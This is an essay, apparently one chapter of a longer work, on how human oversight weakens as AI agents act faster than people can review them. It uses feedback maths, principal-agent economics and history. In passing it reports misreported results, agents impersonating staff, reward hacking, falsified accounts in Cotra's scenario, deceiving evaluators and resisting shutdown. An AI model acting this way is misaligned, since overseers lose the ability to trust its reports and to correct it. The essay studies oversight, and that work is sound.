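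Faster reading would not be enough. In METR's pilot, people with a newer model worked 1.8 times faster than people with an older one. If AI sped up the overseer by the same amount, 80 reviews a day would become 144, or 1.4% of the 10,000 decisions. Reviewing all of them would leave less than three seconds for each. The overseer would have to rely on summaries instead. An AI system could condense the day's work into 80 items, each covering 125 decisions, and the overseer could read all 80.

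The overseer's control then depends on who writes the summary. If the agents under review write it, the overseer can still reject a decision, but knows only what the agents have reported. The overseer is then much like Wiener's patient, whose muscles work but who cannot tell where the legs are.

This can go wrong even when the agents aren't dishonest. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only its conclusions would have learned something false and had no reason to doubt it.

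A firm could have a different AI system check the first one's work. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 decisions are flawed and each check catches 90% of the flaws it is given. One check leaves 50 flawed decisions, and a second leaves 5. But if the two checkers are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, the second may miss all 50. Pennarun, drawing on the quality expert W. E. Deming, points out a related problem in factories, where the first team of human inspectors works less carefully when it knows that a second team will follow.

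Choosing an adviser is difficult for anyone who knows much less than the candidates. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Many of the applicants would behave well in an interview or a work trial, whatever they planned to do later. A second adult hired the same way would be no easier for the child to trust.

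The overseer is better placed than the child in one respect, because a person can understand ordinary purchasing decisions. If the summary misrepresents one item in ten, an overseer who picks 20 items at random and compares them with invoices and bank records has an 88% chance of finding at least one false item. For this to work, the overseer has to choose the items, get the records from a source that the agents can't edit, and be able to tell when something is wrong. A person who can do all of that keeps quite a lot of control while relying on an AI summary. On decisions that the person couldn't judge even with the full records, such as the choice between two approaches to training an AI system, the checks would mostly confirm that the arithmetic was right.

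AI Impacts also suggests that competition could keep AI advisers honest. People already depend on companies more competent than any individual, keep track of which ones deserve trust, and switch when disappointed. This seems right for advice whose quality becomes clear within weeks. Competition offers less protection when the results take ten years to appear, or when the customer never learns what a better adviser would have recommended.

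### Correcting decisions afterwards

People can keep control of a decision's outcome without reviewing the decision, if they notice and correct mistakes in time. A standard kind of calculation from control engineering gives how much time they have to do this.

Let *x* be the size of an error, such as the amount by which a firm is overspending. Left alone, it grows at a rate *a*. People correct it in proportion to its size, but with a delay *T*, so today's correction matches the error as it was *T* days ago. The error then changes at the rate

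d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

where *k* is the strength of the correction. If *k* is smaller than *a*, the error outgrows the correction. If *k* is too large, people overcorrect. They go on cutting spending after the problem has gone, see the shortage too late, overspend to make up for it, and swing back and forth by larger and larger amounts.

Between swings that grow and swings that die away is the case where they stay the same size. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equation gives *a* = *k* cos ω*T* and ω = *k* sin ω*T*. Dividing the second by the first and writing θ for ω*T* gives tan θ = θ ÷ *aT*. For angles between zero and a right angle, tan θ is always larger than θ, so this has a solution only when *aT* is less than 1. If *aT* is 1 or more, no strength of correction works. Below 1, the range of corrections that work depends on how close *aT* is to the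 limit:

| *aT* | Corrections that work, as multiples of *a* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 15 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 1.17 |
| 1 or more | none |

People have to respond within about 1.44 times the error's doubling time. They have ten days if the error doubles every week, 35 hours if it doubles every day, and 87 minutes if it doubles every hour. In practice, they need to respond well within these limits because nobody can judge a correction to within 17%.

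The condition doesn't include the speed ratio. An agent that works 50 times faster than a person may still order stock that arrives once a week, so a manager who checks the warehouse on Monday has plenty of time to reduce the next order. A much slower agent could cause an error that doubles every hour, for instance by corrupting a file that other programs copy and pass on.

Speed matters when each decision feeds directly into the next and nothing physical slows the process down. An error that doubles every week at human speed would then double every 3.4 hours at 50 times human speed. The time to respond would shrink from ten days to less than five hours, so someone who checks every morning would no longer be in control.

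Not every harmful error grows in this way. The stock of unsold bottles in Wiener's factory rises by the same amount each day, so the owner could eventually match production to sales after any delay, but would still be bankrupt. The damage from such an error is roughly the daily loss multiplied by the delay, and what matters is whether the firm can afford it.

People can also stop a system instead of adjusting it, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. A complete stop works however fast an error grows, if someone notices the error before the damage is unacceptable. But it doesn't undo what has already happened, and a long stop may harm an organisation that depends on its agents almost as much as the error does. An overseer who can predict how an error will grow can also do better by correcting for its expected size instead of its earlier size. But predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar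 situations, when people need them most.

### Holding back the major decisions

People don't need to review or correct all 10,000 decisions if they can pick out the few major ones and make those themselves. If each major decision takes an hour, one overseer can make eight a day. That is only 0.08% of the total, but few firms face eight major decisions in a year. People can therefore review a small share of decisions and still fully control the major ones, which makes step 5 look much weaker than one would expect from the numbers in step 1.

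Major decisions can usually wait. A firm that spends a week thinking about a ten-year lease loses very little. Some decisions are urgent, such as how to respond to a cyberattack, and competition between firms or states can make an otherwise harmless delay damaging.

Experience with existing software partly supports this reply. AI Impacts observes that people do not generally lose power by owning software that is far more capable than they are, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. A driver who lets a navigation app choose every turn still chooses the destination. The comparison fits an agent that orders stock according to a firm's plan, but it fits less well if the firm asks the agent to write the plan.

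Someone also has to pick out the major decisions, which is harder than making them. Suppose eight of the 10,000 decisions are major, and a filter flags all eight along with 1% of the rest. The overseer then receives about 108 flagged decisions, of which 100 are false alarms. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes nearly eleven hours, before any time is spent deciding the major ones. If the filter wrongly flags only 0.1%, there are about ten false alarms, which take an hour to review. So the filter has to catch the major decisions and almost never flag routine ones. Simple rules, such as a limit on the sum or the length of a contract, are easy for people to check but miss decisions that are important for other reasons. A filter that uses an AI system's judgement may catch more of those, but it lets the system influence which decisions reach people.

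The agents must also respect the arrangement. The inferiority argument includes the possibility that AI systems will make decisions that nobody allocated to them, and agents have already overstepped in small ways. In October 2026, during an outside company's evaluation of AI behaviour, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They gained no private data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on the incidents. An agent that poses as an employee might also give an approval that only an employee may give. Firms can guard against this by requiring a physical key or a phone call for important approvals, though this adds waiting.

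People can take their time over at least one major decision, what the agents are for, because they settle it before the agents start, when the agents' speed doesn't matter. *Ten counter-arguments* relies on this when it says that people are always involved in choosing the future, if only by designing the AI. Wiener would have accepted the premise and drawn a more worrying conclusion. The less people can intervene later, the more depends on getting the purpose right at the start, as in the case of the bottle factory, whose owner got exactly the output the program specified.

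### When small decisions add up to a major one

Reserving major decisions for people doesn't help if the important outcome comes from thousands of minor ones. Minor decisions add up to a large effect more easily when they share a bias. Suppose each of 10,000 orders is $10 too expensive or $10 too cheap, at random. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about $1,000. If every order is $10 too expensive, the total is off by $100,000. A hundred copies of one model are likely to share the same biases, whereas a hundred human buyers have different habits and prejudices, so their errors partly offset one another.

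Small decisions also add up when each makes the next one more likely. Suppose the wholesaler buys 51% of its goods from one supplier and 49% from another, and the first offers volume discounts. Each extra order lowers that supplier's price, so the agents order more from it. If the supplier's lead of 2 percentage points doubles every seven weeks, it reaches 64 points after 35 weeks, and the split is 82% to 18%. The smaller supplier may then drop the wholesaler or close. The firm now depends on a single supplier, although every order was sensible.

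A manager could have prevented this by checking the suppliers' shares each month, without reviewing any orders. The limit from the feedback calculation is about ten weeks here, so a quarterly check would have been too late. The firm could also require a manager's approval before any supplier's share passes 60%. Totals like these are a good answer to step 5 because they turn thousands of small decisions back into one that a person has time to make.

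Limits work only for totals that somebody thought to track. A firm can easily measure a supplier's share of its spending, but it's much harder to measure whether its staff could still do the purchasing themselves, or whether customers have come to expect something the firm never decided to offer. Nobody is in a position to set limits for a whole economy, and many firms may each stay within sensible limits while together depending on the same few AI systems.

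*Ten counter-arguments* replies that people can't lose control of the future because they never had it, since humanity is a mess of conflicting incentives. AI Impacts similarly lists, as an objection to the speed argument, that deliberate steering may not matter much to whether civilisation survives. Both are probably right that nobody steers the world as a driver steers a car, but people still influence it through what they buy, which jobs they accept, what they refuse to do at work and whom they complain to. People now make nearly all of these small decisions, so the combined result reflects what people want, however badly. If AI agents made most of them, that influence would depend on how faithfully the agents represented the wishes of the people they acted for.

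## The analogy of a boss who is rarely available

Chief executives already rely on other people to represent their wishes in thousands of decisions they never see. Aguirre imagines the same arrangement with a chief executive who thinks, talks and sleeps at one fiftieth of the company's speed. In Clark's summary, the staff mean well but find bureaucratic ways to bypass their boss so that the company can run in real time.

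An hour-long meeting with this boss takes 50 company hours, which is more than a forty-hour working week. During an eight-hour night, 400 hours pass at the company. AI agents don't need rest, so they could do ten forty-hour weeks of work in that time. Human staff who went home every evening would do about two and a half, because 400 hours is less than 17 days. When the boss returns from a fortnight's holiday, nearly two years have passed at the company.

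Ordinary bosses of large organisations have just as little time for each person. An executive who works 2,000 hours a year and is responsible for 8,000 people has 15 minutes a year for each of them. But an ordinary boss can leave a meeting and settle an urgent question in six minutes. When the slow boss spends six minutes on it, the staff wait five hours, and neither an assistant nor better scheduling can shorten that wait.

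### How loyal staff work around a slow boss

Suppose a supplier makes the company an offer that is open for three days. The boss has 86 minutes to hear about it and decide, but is asleep. The staff guess based on what the boss chose last time. The boss wakes up and approves, so the staff guess more readily next time.

The staff also save up their questions. Answering 40 questions at six minutes each takes the boss four hours, which is 200 hours for the company, and the early answers are out of date before the last one arrives. So the staff attach a draft decision to each question, and the boss only has to approve it. Somebody then suggests letting a deputy settle anything below $50,000. The boss sensibly agrees, because the deputy's drafts have been good. Later the company outgrows that limit, and the deputy raises it while the boss is asleep.

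Raising the limit is a major decision, and the boss did not make it, even though nobody disobeyed an order and the boss consented to nearly every step.

A boss with very little time can steer a company by concentrating on its values. On the blog apenwarr, Pennarun discusses a management book's claim that executives in large organisations don't set strategy, because they can't enforce one. Employees follow the company's values first, and executives maintain those values by sending back decisions that conflict with them and dismissing people who won't follow them. This takes far fewer hours than reviewing decisions, so it might suit a slow boss. But the company goes through fifty years for each year of the boss's life, and values can change a great deal in that time, especially if the people who interpret them day to day also benefit from a looser interpretation.

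### Why an overloaded boss signs

Economists have studied the same loss of authority in ordinary firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects that look alike at first. At least one would be very bad for the boss. Both try to find out which project is which, and the boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

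A boss who has found out chooses their own favourite project, worth *B*. A boss who hasn't won't choose at random, for fear of picking a bad one, and approves whatever the subordinate proposes. The proposal is worth α*B* to the boss on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far the subordinate's choice suits the boss. The boss's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*) *e* α*B* − the cost of the boss's effort

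Here *EB* comes from decisions the boss really makes, and (1 − *E*) *e* α*B* comes from decisions the subordinate makes in the boss's name.

The subordinate's effort also depends on the boss, since it makes little sense to work out a proposal that the boss will probably overrule. In the simplest version of the equations, *e* = 1 − *E*. Let *B* be 100, and compare a boss who understands half of the choices with one who has a fiftieth as much time for each choice and understands 1%. The payoffs don't subtract anything for the boss's effort.

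| | Boss understands 50% | Boss understands 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Boss decides | 50% | 1% |
| Subordinate decides | 25% | 98% |
| Neither finds a project | 25% | 1% |
| Boss's payoff if α = 0.8 | 70 | 79 |
| Boss's payoff if α = 0.3 | 57.5 | 30 |

The boss has the same formal authority in both columns and could overrule any proposal, but has almost no real authority in the second. With these numbers, the boss gains from being hard to reach if α is above about two-thirds, because the subordinate works harder and finds a worthwhile project almost every time. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does better by giving its boss more subordinates than the boss can properly oversee, since an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere.

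So the slow boss loses control in either case, but loses money only if the staff want something different. If profits arrive promptly, the boss can tell a profit of 79 from one of 30 and respond, but if they take ten years, the boss may learn α much too late.

Urgency makes a boss more likely to approve proposals without investigating them. Suppose the boss needs two days on average to find out which project is best, and the opportunity earns nothing in the meantime. In a simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's condition, investigating is worthwhile only while the opportunity has more than α ÷ (1 − α) times two days left to run. At α = 0.8 that is eight days, so an ordinary boss would spend up to 22 days investigating an opportunity that lasts 30. For the slow boss, 30 company days go by in 14 hours, so the best policy is to approve at once. This is true even at α = 0.3, where the threshold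 is about 21 hours. Under enough time pressure, a sensible boss approves proposals even from a subordinate whose aims are mostly different, provided the proposals are still better than doing nothing.

The model also suggests that subordinates may stop explaining things. If a subordinate usually knows the answer and expects the boss to approve it, informing the boss helps the subordinate only when the boss's own choice would suit the subordinate almost as well. Otherwise it is easier to keep the boss uninformed. If the subordinate can produce evidence that is quick to verify, a boss who knows nothing else about the projects can still guard against the ruinous one by refusing to sign until the evidence rules it out.

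The right to reverse a decision doesn't solve the problem either. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the point that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top whatever the boss has promised. But if cancelling a project that has already begun costs $30,000, a rational boss will let it continue if it would lose less than that. In a fast company, the cost of cancelling also rises while the boss is thinking, because other people build on the decision.

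### Shareholders who vote once a year

Shareholders are slow principals in much the same sense. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that ownership had separated from control in large American companies. A company might have many thousands of owners, each with a tiny stake, who voted once a year and mostly signed the proxy forms management sent them.

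Besides having little time, these owners had little reason to look closely. If 10,000 people own equal shares, an investigation that would save the company $1 million is worth $100 to each of them, but whoever carries it out pays the whole cost. Aghion and Tirole likewise conclude that, in most cases, owners who share the returns monitor less and the managers gain real authority.

Shareholders kept the right to elect directors and to vote on mergers and changes to the company's charter. They also kept their claim on the profits and could sell their shares. They no longer chose products, prices or executives, and in practice they often didn't choose the directors either, because management picked the candidates.

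The threat of a takeover or a proxy fight, in which a rival group asks shareholders to vote out the board, restored some control. The investigation that was worth $100 to a small owner would be worth $200,000 to a buyer with 20% of the shares, so the buyer has good reason to pay for it. American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 helped by requiring companies to publish information that outsiders could compare. Most shareholders remained as slow and inattentive as before, but they benefited from a few specialists who were no slower than the managers and made money by finding mistakes. Takeovers are expensive, though, so managers could still get away with a lot.

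### Letters that took months

Distance used to make principals slow to respond. The East India Company's directors in London could wait a year or more for a reply from Bengal. In 1757 Robert Clive, the company's commander there, defeated the province's ruler at Plassey and replaced him. The directors learned of the battle months later.

The East India Company's directors kept control of appointments, ships, capital and the sale of cargoes in London. They lost control of war and alliances, along with much of the profit, because their employees also traded for themselves. Parliament intervened in 1773 and 1784, creating a governor-general in Bengal and a board of ministers to supervise the directors. The act of 1784 also condemned wars of conquest, but Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, fought several anyway. His superiors in London objected to the expense and had the power to remove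 him. He left in 1805, but they could not undo seven years of his decisions, and the company kept most of the territory.

Diplomats had similar freedom, but their governments had a better safeguard. In 1803 the American envoys in Paris, Robert Livingston and James Monroe, had authority to spend about $10 million on New Orleans and nearby land. France offered all of Louisiana for $15 million. Asking Washington would have taken months, so the envoys accepted. The treaty would bind the United States only after ratification, however, and the Senate approved it that October. The government therefore had time to understand the purchase and could have refused it, although the terms were attractive.

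Luuk argues that even an AI system able to manipulate people into granting it control would have to get through institutional and technical chokepoints before the transfer was decisive. Ratification is an institutional chokepoint of this kind. It works when nothing irreversible happens until the principal signs, but it would not have helped with Plassey, because a battle can't be undone if the directors later refuse to approve it.

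After a lasting telegraph cable joined Europe and North America in 1866, governments could send new instructions across the Atlantic within a day, and they took back many decisions they had left to their envoys. The telegraph worked well because ministers could already think as fast as ambassadors, and only the post was slow. The chief executive in Aguirre's analogy has the opposite problem, because messages arrive immediately but the executive takes weeks of company time to consider them.

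Faster messages can make that problem worse. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and a week later Germany gave Russia 12. Such deadlines would have been unworkable before the telegraph, when a courier needed days to cross the continent and ministers had that time to think.

### Could AI do for bosses what the telegraph did?

Sloan (2025), in *The cybernetic CEO*, expects AI agents to strengthen chief executives, who could control their teams far more directly. At present, a chief executive who wants to change how a business works passes the order down through layers of people.

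*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives an economic version of the argument. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this objection by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting head office process much more of it. For example, Walmart's analysts can learn things from sales records that only a local shopkeeper used to know.

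Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a head office and two local managers, who might run branches of a café chain. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and *s* the share of that value the manager could realise alone. If the managers' knowledge can be transferred to head office, central ownership is certain to do better when λ exceeds 1 + 3*s*. For a manager who could realise 20% alone, joint direction has to raise the value of the effort by more than 60%. If the knowledge can't be transferred, head office can't achieve this gain, and local ownership does better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms and less independence for local managers, and find that early evidence largely fits.

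This is good evidence that AI can move decisions to head office, but it doesn't show who makes them there. The model treats head office as a single party, whereas in a real company it would consist of a few people and the AI systems that read the branches' data. The café managers could lose authority to head office while the people there lost it to their own systems. To return from the second column of the earlier table to the first, a boss would have to understand fifty times as many proposals in the same working day. AI could help by explaining each proposal, but the boss would then depend on its explanations.

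### Where the analogy fails

In the thought experiment, the boss is the only slow party. Customers and rivals move at the company's speed, so the company misses opportunities whenever it waits for the boss. Currently, though, most of the people AI agents deal with work human hours, so when an agent waits overnight for an answer, often nothing has changed by morning. The analogy becomes more accurate as more customers, suppliers and rivals use agents themselves.

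Waiting also doesn't bother an AI agent. An employee who had to wait ten weeks for a reply would be bored and frustrated, and might resign. As prerat points out, a language model experiences no time between its turn and the user's reply, and it often has no information about how long the user took. The owner still loses business and has equipment sitting idle during the delay. Pressure to stop consulting the boss would therefore come mainly from other people in the firm. That makes it easier to resist in one way, because people can decide to accept those losses.

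Human staff, however, remember their boss. By prerat's estimate, a model running at ordinary speed uses up its working memory in about an hour. A model working all night might then have to start afresh seven times, each time relying on notes from the previous session. If the notes paraphrase the boss's instructions, small errors can accumulate. Copying the original instructions into every set of notes would prevent much of this, but anything the boss never wrote down could still be lost.

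An owner of AI agents has several powers that the slow chief executive lacks:

- Slowing the company down. An owner can switch the agents off at night. Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* proposes legal caps on the computing power used to run AI, partly to stop it from operating too quickly.
- Making copies. An owner can give the same proposal to two copies of an agent, tell only one of them what the boss would prefer, and see whether the advice changes.
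- Reading the record. The owner can keep everything the agents write, whereas staff have conversations that nobody records.
- Resetting. The owner can restore last week's version of an agent that has started to behave badly.

These advantages make the slow boss a poor guide to what a careful owner could do, but they have limits. Ten agents writing 50 tokens a second would produce 14.4 million tokens in an eight-hour night. Counting a token as a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 960 hours to get through them. Resetting an agent doesn't bring back the money it has spent. A firm that switches its agents off at night also gives an advantage to rivals that don't.

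Human staff come with safeguards that a boss does not have to create. They share most of the boss's sense of what would be outrageous, they need their salaries, and they can go to prison. If a manager tells an accountant to hide a loss, the accountant may refuse or call the regulator. Firms depend on this so much that they rarely write it down. Training may give an AI agent equally good habits, but the agent has no career or liberty to lose if the training fails.

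The power to dismiss also works differently. When a chief executive fires a dishonest deputy, the other deputies learn from it. An AI model can be replaced without notice or severance pay, but the replacement may have learned the same habits from similar training data. The threat of replacement deters an agent only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and the change may be unwelcome. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an earlier chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, notes that AI systems under test have sometimes deceived their evaluators and tried to avoid being shut down.

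The thought experiment is too optimistic in one important respect, because the staff are faster than the boss but no cleverer, so a boss with enough time could understand everything they did. After imagining a company that runs at a hundred times the boss's speed, the same chapter replaces the boss with a fern that is supposed to control General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not give an order about cars. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would similarly struggle to give sensible instructions to a superintelligent system, even one willing to obey. An ant colony might manage to ask for sugar, but it couldn't ask for a change in pesticide law, however much people wanted to help. Slowing the system down would not solve the problem of giving it sensible instructions.

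Keep the Future Human supports the fern comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics. Roughly, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has ways to vary. Taken literally, the law would mean that no chief executive controls a large company. In practice, chief executives care about only some of what their companies do, and their deputies provide most of the control they lack themselves. The law is therefore less decisive than it looks, but it shows how much depends on whether the deputies want what the boss wants.

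### Living with firms more capable than oneself

A supermarket chain knows more than any of its customers, works around the clock and employs better lawyers, but its customers still decide what to have for dinner. If people live safely alongside firms far more capable than they are, perhaps they could do the same with AI systems.

Aguirre partly agrees. *Keep the Future Human* accepts that AI systems at the level of human experts might be manageable, because the world already more or less manages many very clever and determined people. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* goes further. It uses examples from nature and human history to argue that parties with conflicting goals very often settle into a balance that is not catastrophic for either, and that there is no reason to expect people and AI to be different.

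*Precedents for the unprecedented* draws the opposite lesson from history. When a much cleverer and better organised party arrives, it usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself, and the earlier inhabitants can't undo the result. Whether a balance of power lasts depends on what each side can do to the other, and people have mostly faced opponents who needed something from them or could not overpower them.

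Firms fit that description well. A supermarket needs customers, and rival chains compete for them. Its employees also shop, vote and obey the law, and courts can enforce a judgment against any chain. So the objection is right that greater ability doesn't by itself give a firm control over people, but it shows this only for firms made up of humans, under governments strong enough to restrain them.

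The East India Company shows what can happen without such a government. By 1765 it was collecting Bengal's taxes, and its customers and neighbours there had no court or parliament that could stop it. Its own slow directors couldn't stop it either. Parliament in London did not begin to regulate its rule until 1773, sixteen years after the Battle of Plassey. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that reform can't wait that long with AI, because some safeguards, such as agreements to share power and improvements to slow-moving institutions, will be feasible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes explosive.

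## How rewards for results move decisions to AI

Owners who cannot follow what their AI agents do can still see the results and reward the agents for them. An outcome-based reward is a training or pay signal that depends only on the result. A process-based reward depends on whether an overseer judges each step to be good. Judging results takes much less of the overseer's time, so it appeals to people in charge of systems that work much faster than they do, but it leaves the agents to choose the steps.

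### Cotra's story of Alex

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how a company can shift from judging steps to judging results without anyone choosing to. In this scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex, which first learns to predict text and images and to imitate what people do on a computer. Magma then trains it by reward, also called reinforcement learning, on many kinds of tasks, from proving theorems to giving business advice. People score its work, sometimes using automatic measures such as the points won in a game.

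At this stage people can judge much of what Alex does one action at a time. Then Magma puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work in research and across the business, and keeps training them on the results. The copies act too fast for anyone to follow, and they use knowledge from training that nobody at Magma shares. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Cotra gave the example of deciding how many toothbrushes to stock in a warehouse in Indiana. Alex may have a good sense of the right number from long experience of stocking warehouses, and a manager who disagrees can't tell which of them is right.

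People at Magma therefore keep giving rewards, but for larger and larger pieces of work. They can no longer judge how many widgets the Tulsa factory should make this quarter, so they ask whether profits are rising.

Cotra's scenario rests on strong assumptions: Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, this kind of training is enough to produce one, and Magma takes only basic precautions. Cotra assumed the racing and the basic precautions to show what would happen without special safety efforts, and expected real development to be more gradual. Alex later seizes power, but the shift to rewarding results requires only agents that work faster than people can judge and know things that people don't.

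### How the choice of means goes to the agents

Somebody who rewards a single action has to judge it, which takes time and knowledge. Ten agents that together make 10,000 decisions a day make 650,000 in a quarter of 65 working days, but rewarding them for quarterly profit requires only one judgment for all of those decisions.

Many different sets of 650,000 decisions would produce the same profit. Alex might keep the Tulsa factory open and press its suppliers for lower prices, or close the factory and buy the widgets abroad. If both plans earn the same profit, they get the same reward, and what people at Magma think about closing factories doesn't affect the training. The training strengthens whichever plan Alex tried and found profitable. People still choose the goal, but Alex makes the major decision of whether to close the factory.

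The people giving the reward also see profit only through a report, which improves when the business does better or is presented better. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Cotra said that Alex learns to take actions that cause people to enter a high number, and that these are often, but not always, good actions. People can check whether code passes its tests more easily than whether it will be easy to maintain, so training favours passing tests. They lower the score when they discover a mistake, so training also favours mistakes they don't discover. In the extreme case, Alex could falsify the quarterly accounts and keep earning rewards for as long as the accounts looked good.

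Auditing can make honest work score higher than embellishing reports. Suppose an hour of honest work adds 1 point to Alex's score, while an hour spent embellishing the report adds 3 points if nobody notices and subtracts 5 if an auditor does. Honest work then scores higher on average only if auditors catch more than a quarter of the cases. But a penalty can teach a model either to stop embellishing reports or to do it only where auditors don't look, and those auditors give both behaviors the same score.

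Firms have long paid some people by results, and salespeople on commission have found ways to make a quarter look better than it was. Commission still works fairly well because sales managers know roughly how selling is done and can recognise a suspicious deal, but Alex's managers would have lost that kind of knowledge.

### When asking permission pays

An agent can give a decision back to people by asking before it acts. Whether an outcome-based reward encourages this depends on how much is lost by asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) relates this question to the value of information, a theory that dates back to the 1950s and 1960s. In this theory, an answer is worth getting if it is expected to improve the decision by more than what is lost by asking.

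Suppose an agent's intended action is wrong with probability *q*, and a wrong action loses *L*. If the agent acts at once, it loses *qL* on average. If it asks, a person corrects any error, but the agent waits *d* hours and forgoes work worth *c* an hour, which costs *cd*. Asking improves the expected result only if

*qL* > *cd*, or equivalently *L* > *cd* ÷ *q*

If an agent's work is worth $100 an hour, waiting eight hours for a person's answer costs $800. If 1% of its actions are wrong, it should ask only when an error would lose more than $800 ÷ 0.01 = $80,000. An agent with 50 times the output loses $5,000 for each hour it waits, so the same wait costs $40,000 and the threshold rises to $4 million. A decision that could lose $1 million is therefore well worth asking about at human speed but not at 50 times the output, even though the chance of error is the same.

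This assumes the agent does nothing while it waits. If it can fill 90% of the wait with other work of equal value, asking costs $4,000 and the threshold falls to $400,000. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that can search for missing information, work on other parts of the task, or ask a person who is only sometimes available. They found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works.

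Searching before asking often makes sense, but less so as searches fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the firm's records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the next search's chance of success starts at 25% and falls to 17%, 10% and 6% after one, two and three failures. They also found that agents should coordinate when they ask, because each question delays the answers to the others. Across 864 simulated cases, a rule that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

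However, a very fast agent may run out of other work while it waits for an answer. If it produces 50 times as much as a person, staying busy for 90% of an eight-hour wait requires tasks that would take a person 360 hours and don't depend on the answer.

A firm can also penalise the agent for skipping a required question, whatever the result. If the penalty is $30,000 and the firm always notices, the agent should ask when *qL* + $30,000 exceeds $40,000, which lowers the threshold from $4 million to $1 million. A penalty above $40,000 makes asking worthwhile every time. At human speed, any penalty above $800 would have been enough. If a firm installs faster agents without raising its penalties, the penalties will stop working.

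The threshold rises again if some of the loss, such as harm to customers or damage that emerges years later, does not appear in the quarter's results. If a tenth of the loss appears there, an agent rewarded for those results has reason to ask only when the true loss exceeds $40 million.

| Situation, with an eight-hour wait and a 1% chance of error | Cost of asking | Ask if an error would lose more than |
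|---|---|---|
| Human output, $100 an hour | $800 | $80,000 |
| 50 times the output | $40,000 | $4 million |
| 50 times, with other work for 90% of the wait | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| 50 times, with a $30,000 penalty for not asking | $10,000 after allowing for the penalty | $1 million |
| 50 times, with a tenth of the loss in the report | $40,000 | $40 million |

*L* should count only the damage that remains after people have corrected the error. If they can cancel a wrong order for $500, the loss is $500, and even the slow agent should place the order without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that works out the value of a question before asking it. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that asking had no advantage. On household planning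 tasks, with another AI model playing the user, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

Existing agents may not calculate any of this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models were poor at judging when a question would help, and asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, however, reports that the coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Experienced users approved more actions automatically, but also stepped in more often when something looked wrong.

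So rewards for results don't have to stop AI agents from asking people, at least where people answer quickly. A programmer sitting at the keyboard may reply within a minute, and a one-minute wait costs even the fast agent in the example only $83. That agent should then ask whenever an error would cost more than about $8,300.

### Rewards in training and rewards in the market

Developers score a model's results during training, and those scores shape its behavior. Customers and investors also reward firms for results, which shapes how much freedom firms give their AI agents. For example, a developer could train an agent to ask for approval before every large payment, but a customer could then turn off that step because a rival's agents pay immediately.

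Firms are using more agents. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. They also describe customer-service agents at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which pass cases to people according to rules that the company can adjust when staff are scarce. Adjusting the rules this way makes sense under the formula, because a staff shortage makes the wait longer. It also means that the number of decisions that reach a person can depend on how many staff are available as well as on how much is at stake.

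Companies compete to sell AI agents that need less supervision. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calls freedom from supervision the sales pitch for highly capable agents. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user even once. Some of its business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since one counts chats and the other counts actions, but Cursor clearly regards fewer interruptions as a success. Its software still checks the actions, and when it blocks one, the agent can often find a safer way to continue.

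Markets also punish firms for disasters, but disasters are too rare for this to make firms reliably careful. Suppose a firm makes 20 decisions a year that each carry a 1% chance of losing $10 million, and asking a person about each one would cost $40,000. The firm should ask, because each $40,000 avoids an expected loss of $100,000. But a firm that never asks has an 82% chance of getting through the year without a disaster, and it then reports $800,000 more profit than a rival that always asks. Investors comparing one year's results will usually prefer the firm that never asks. Training has a similar weakness, because a model may complete many practice tasks without encountering the rare failure that would have taught it to ask.

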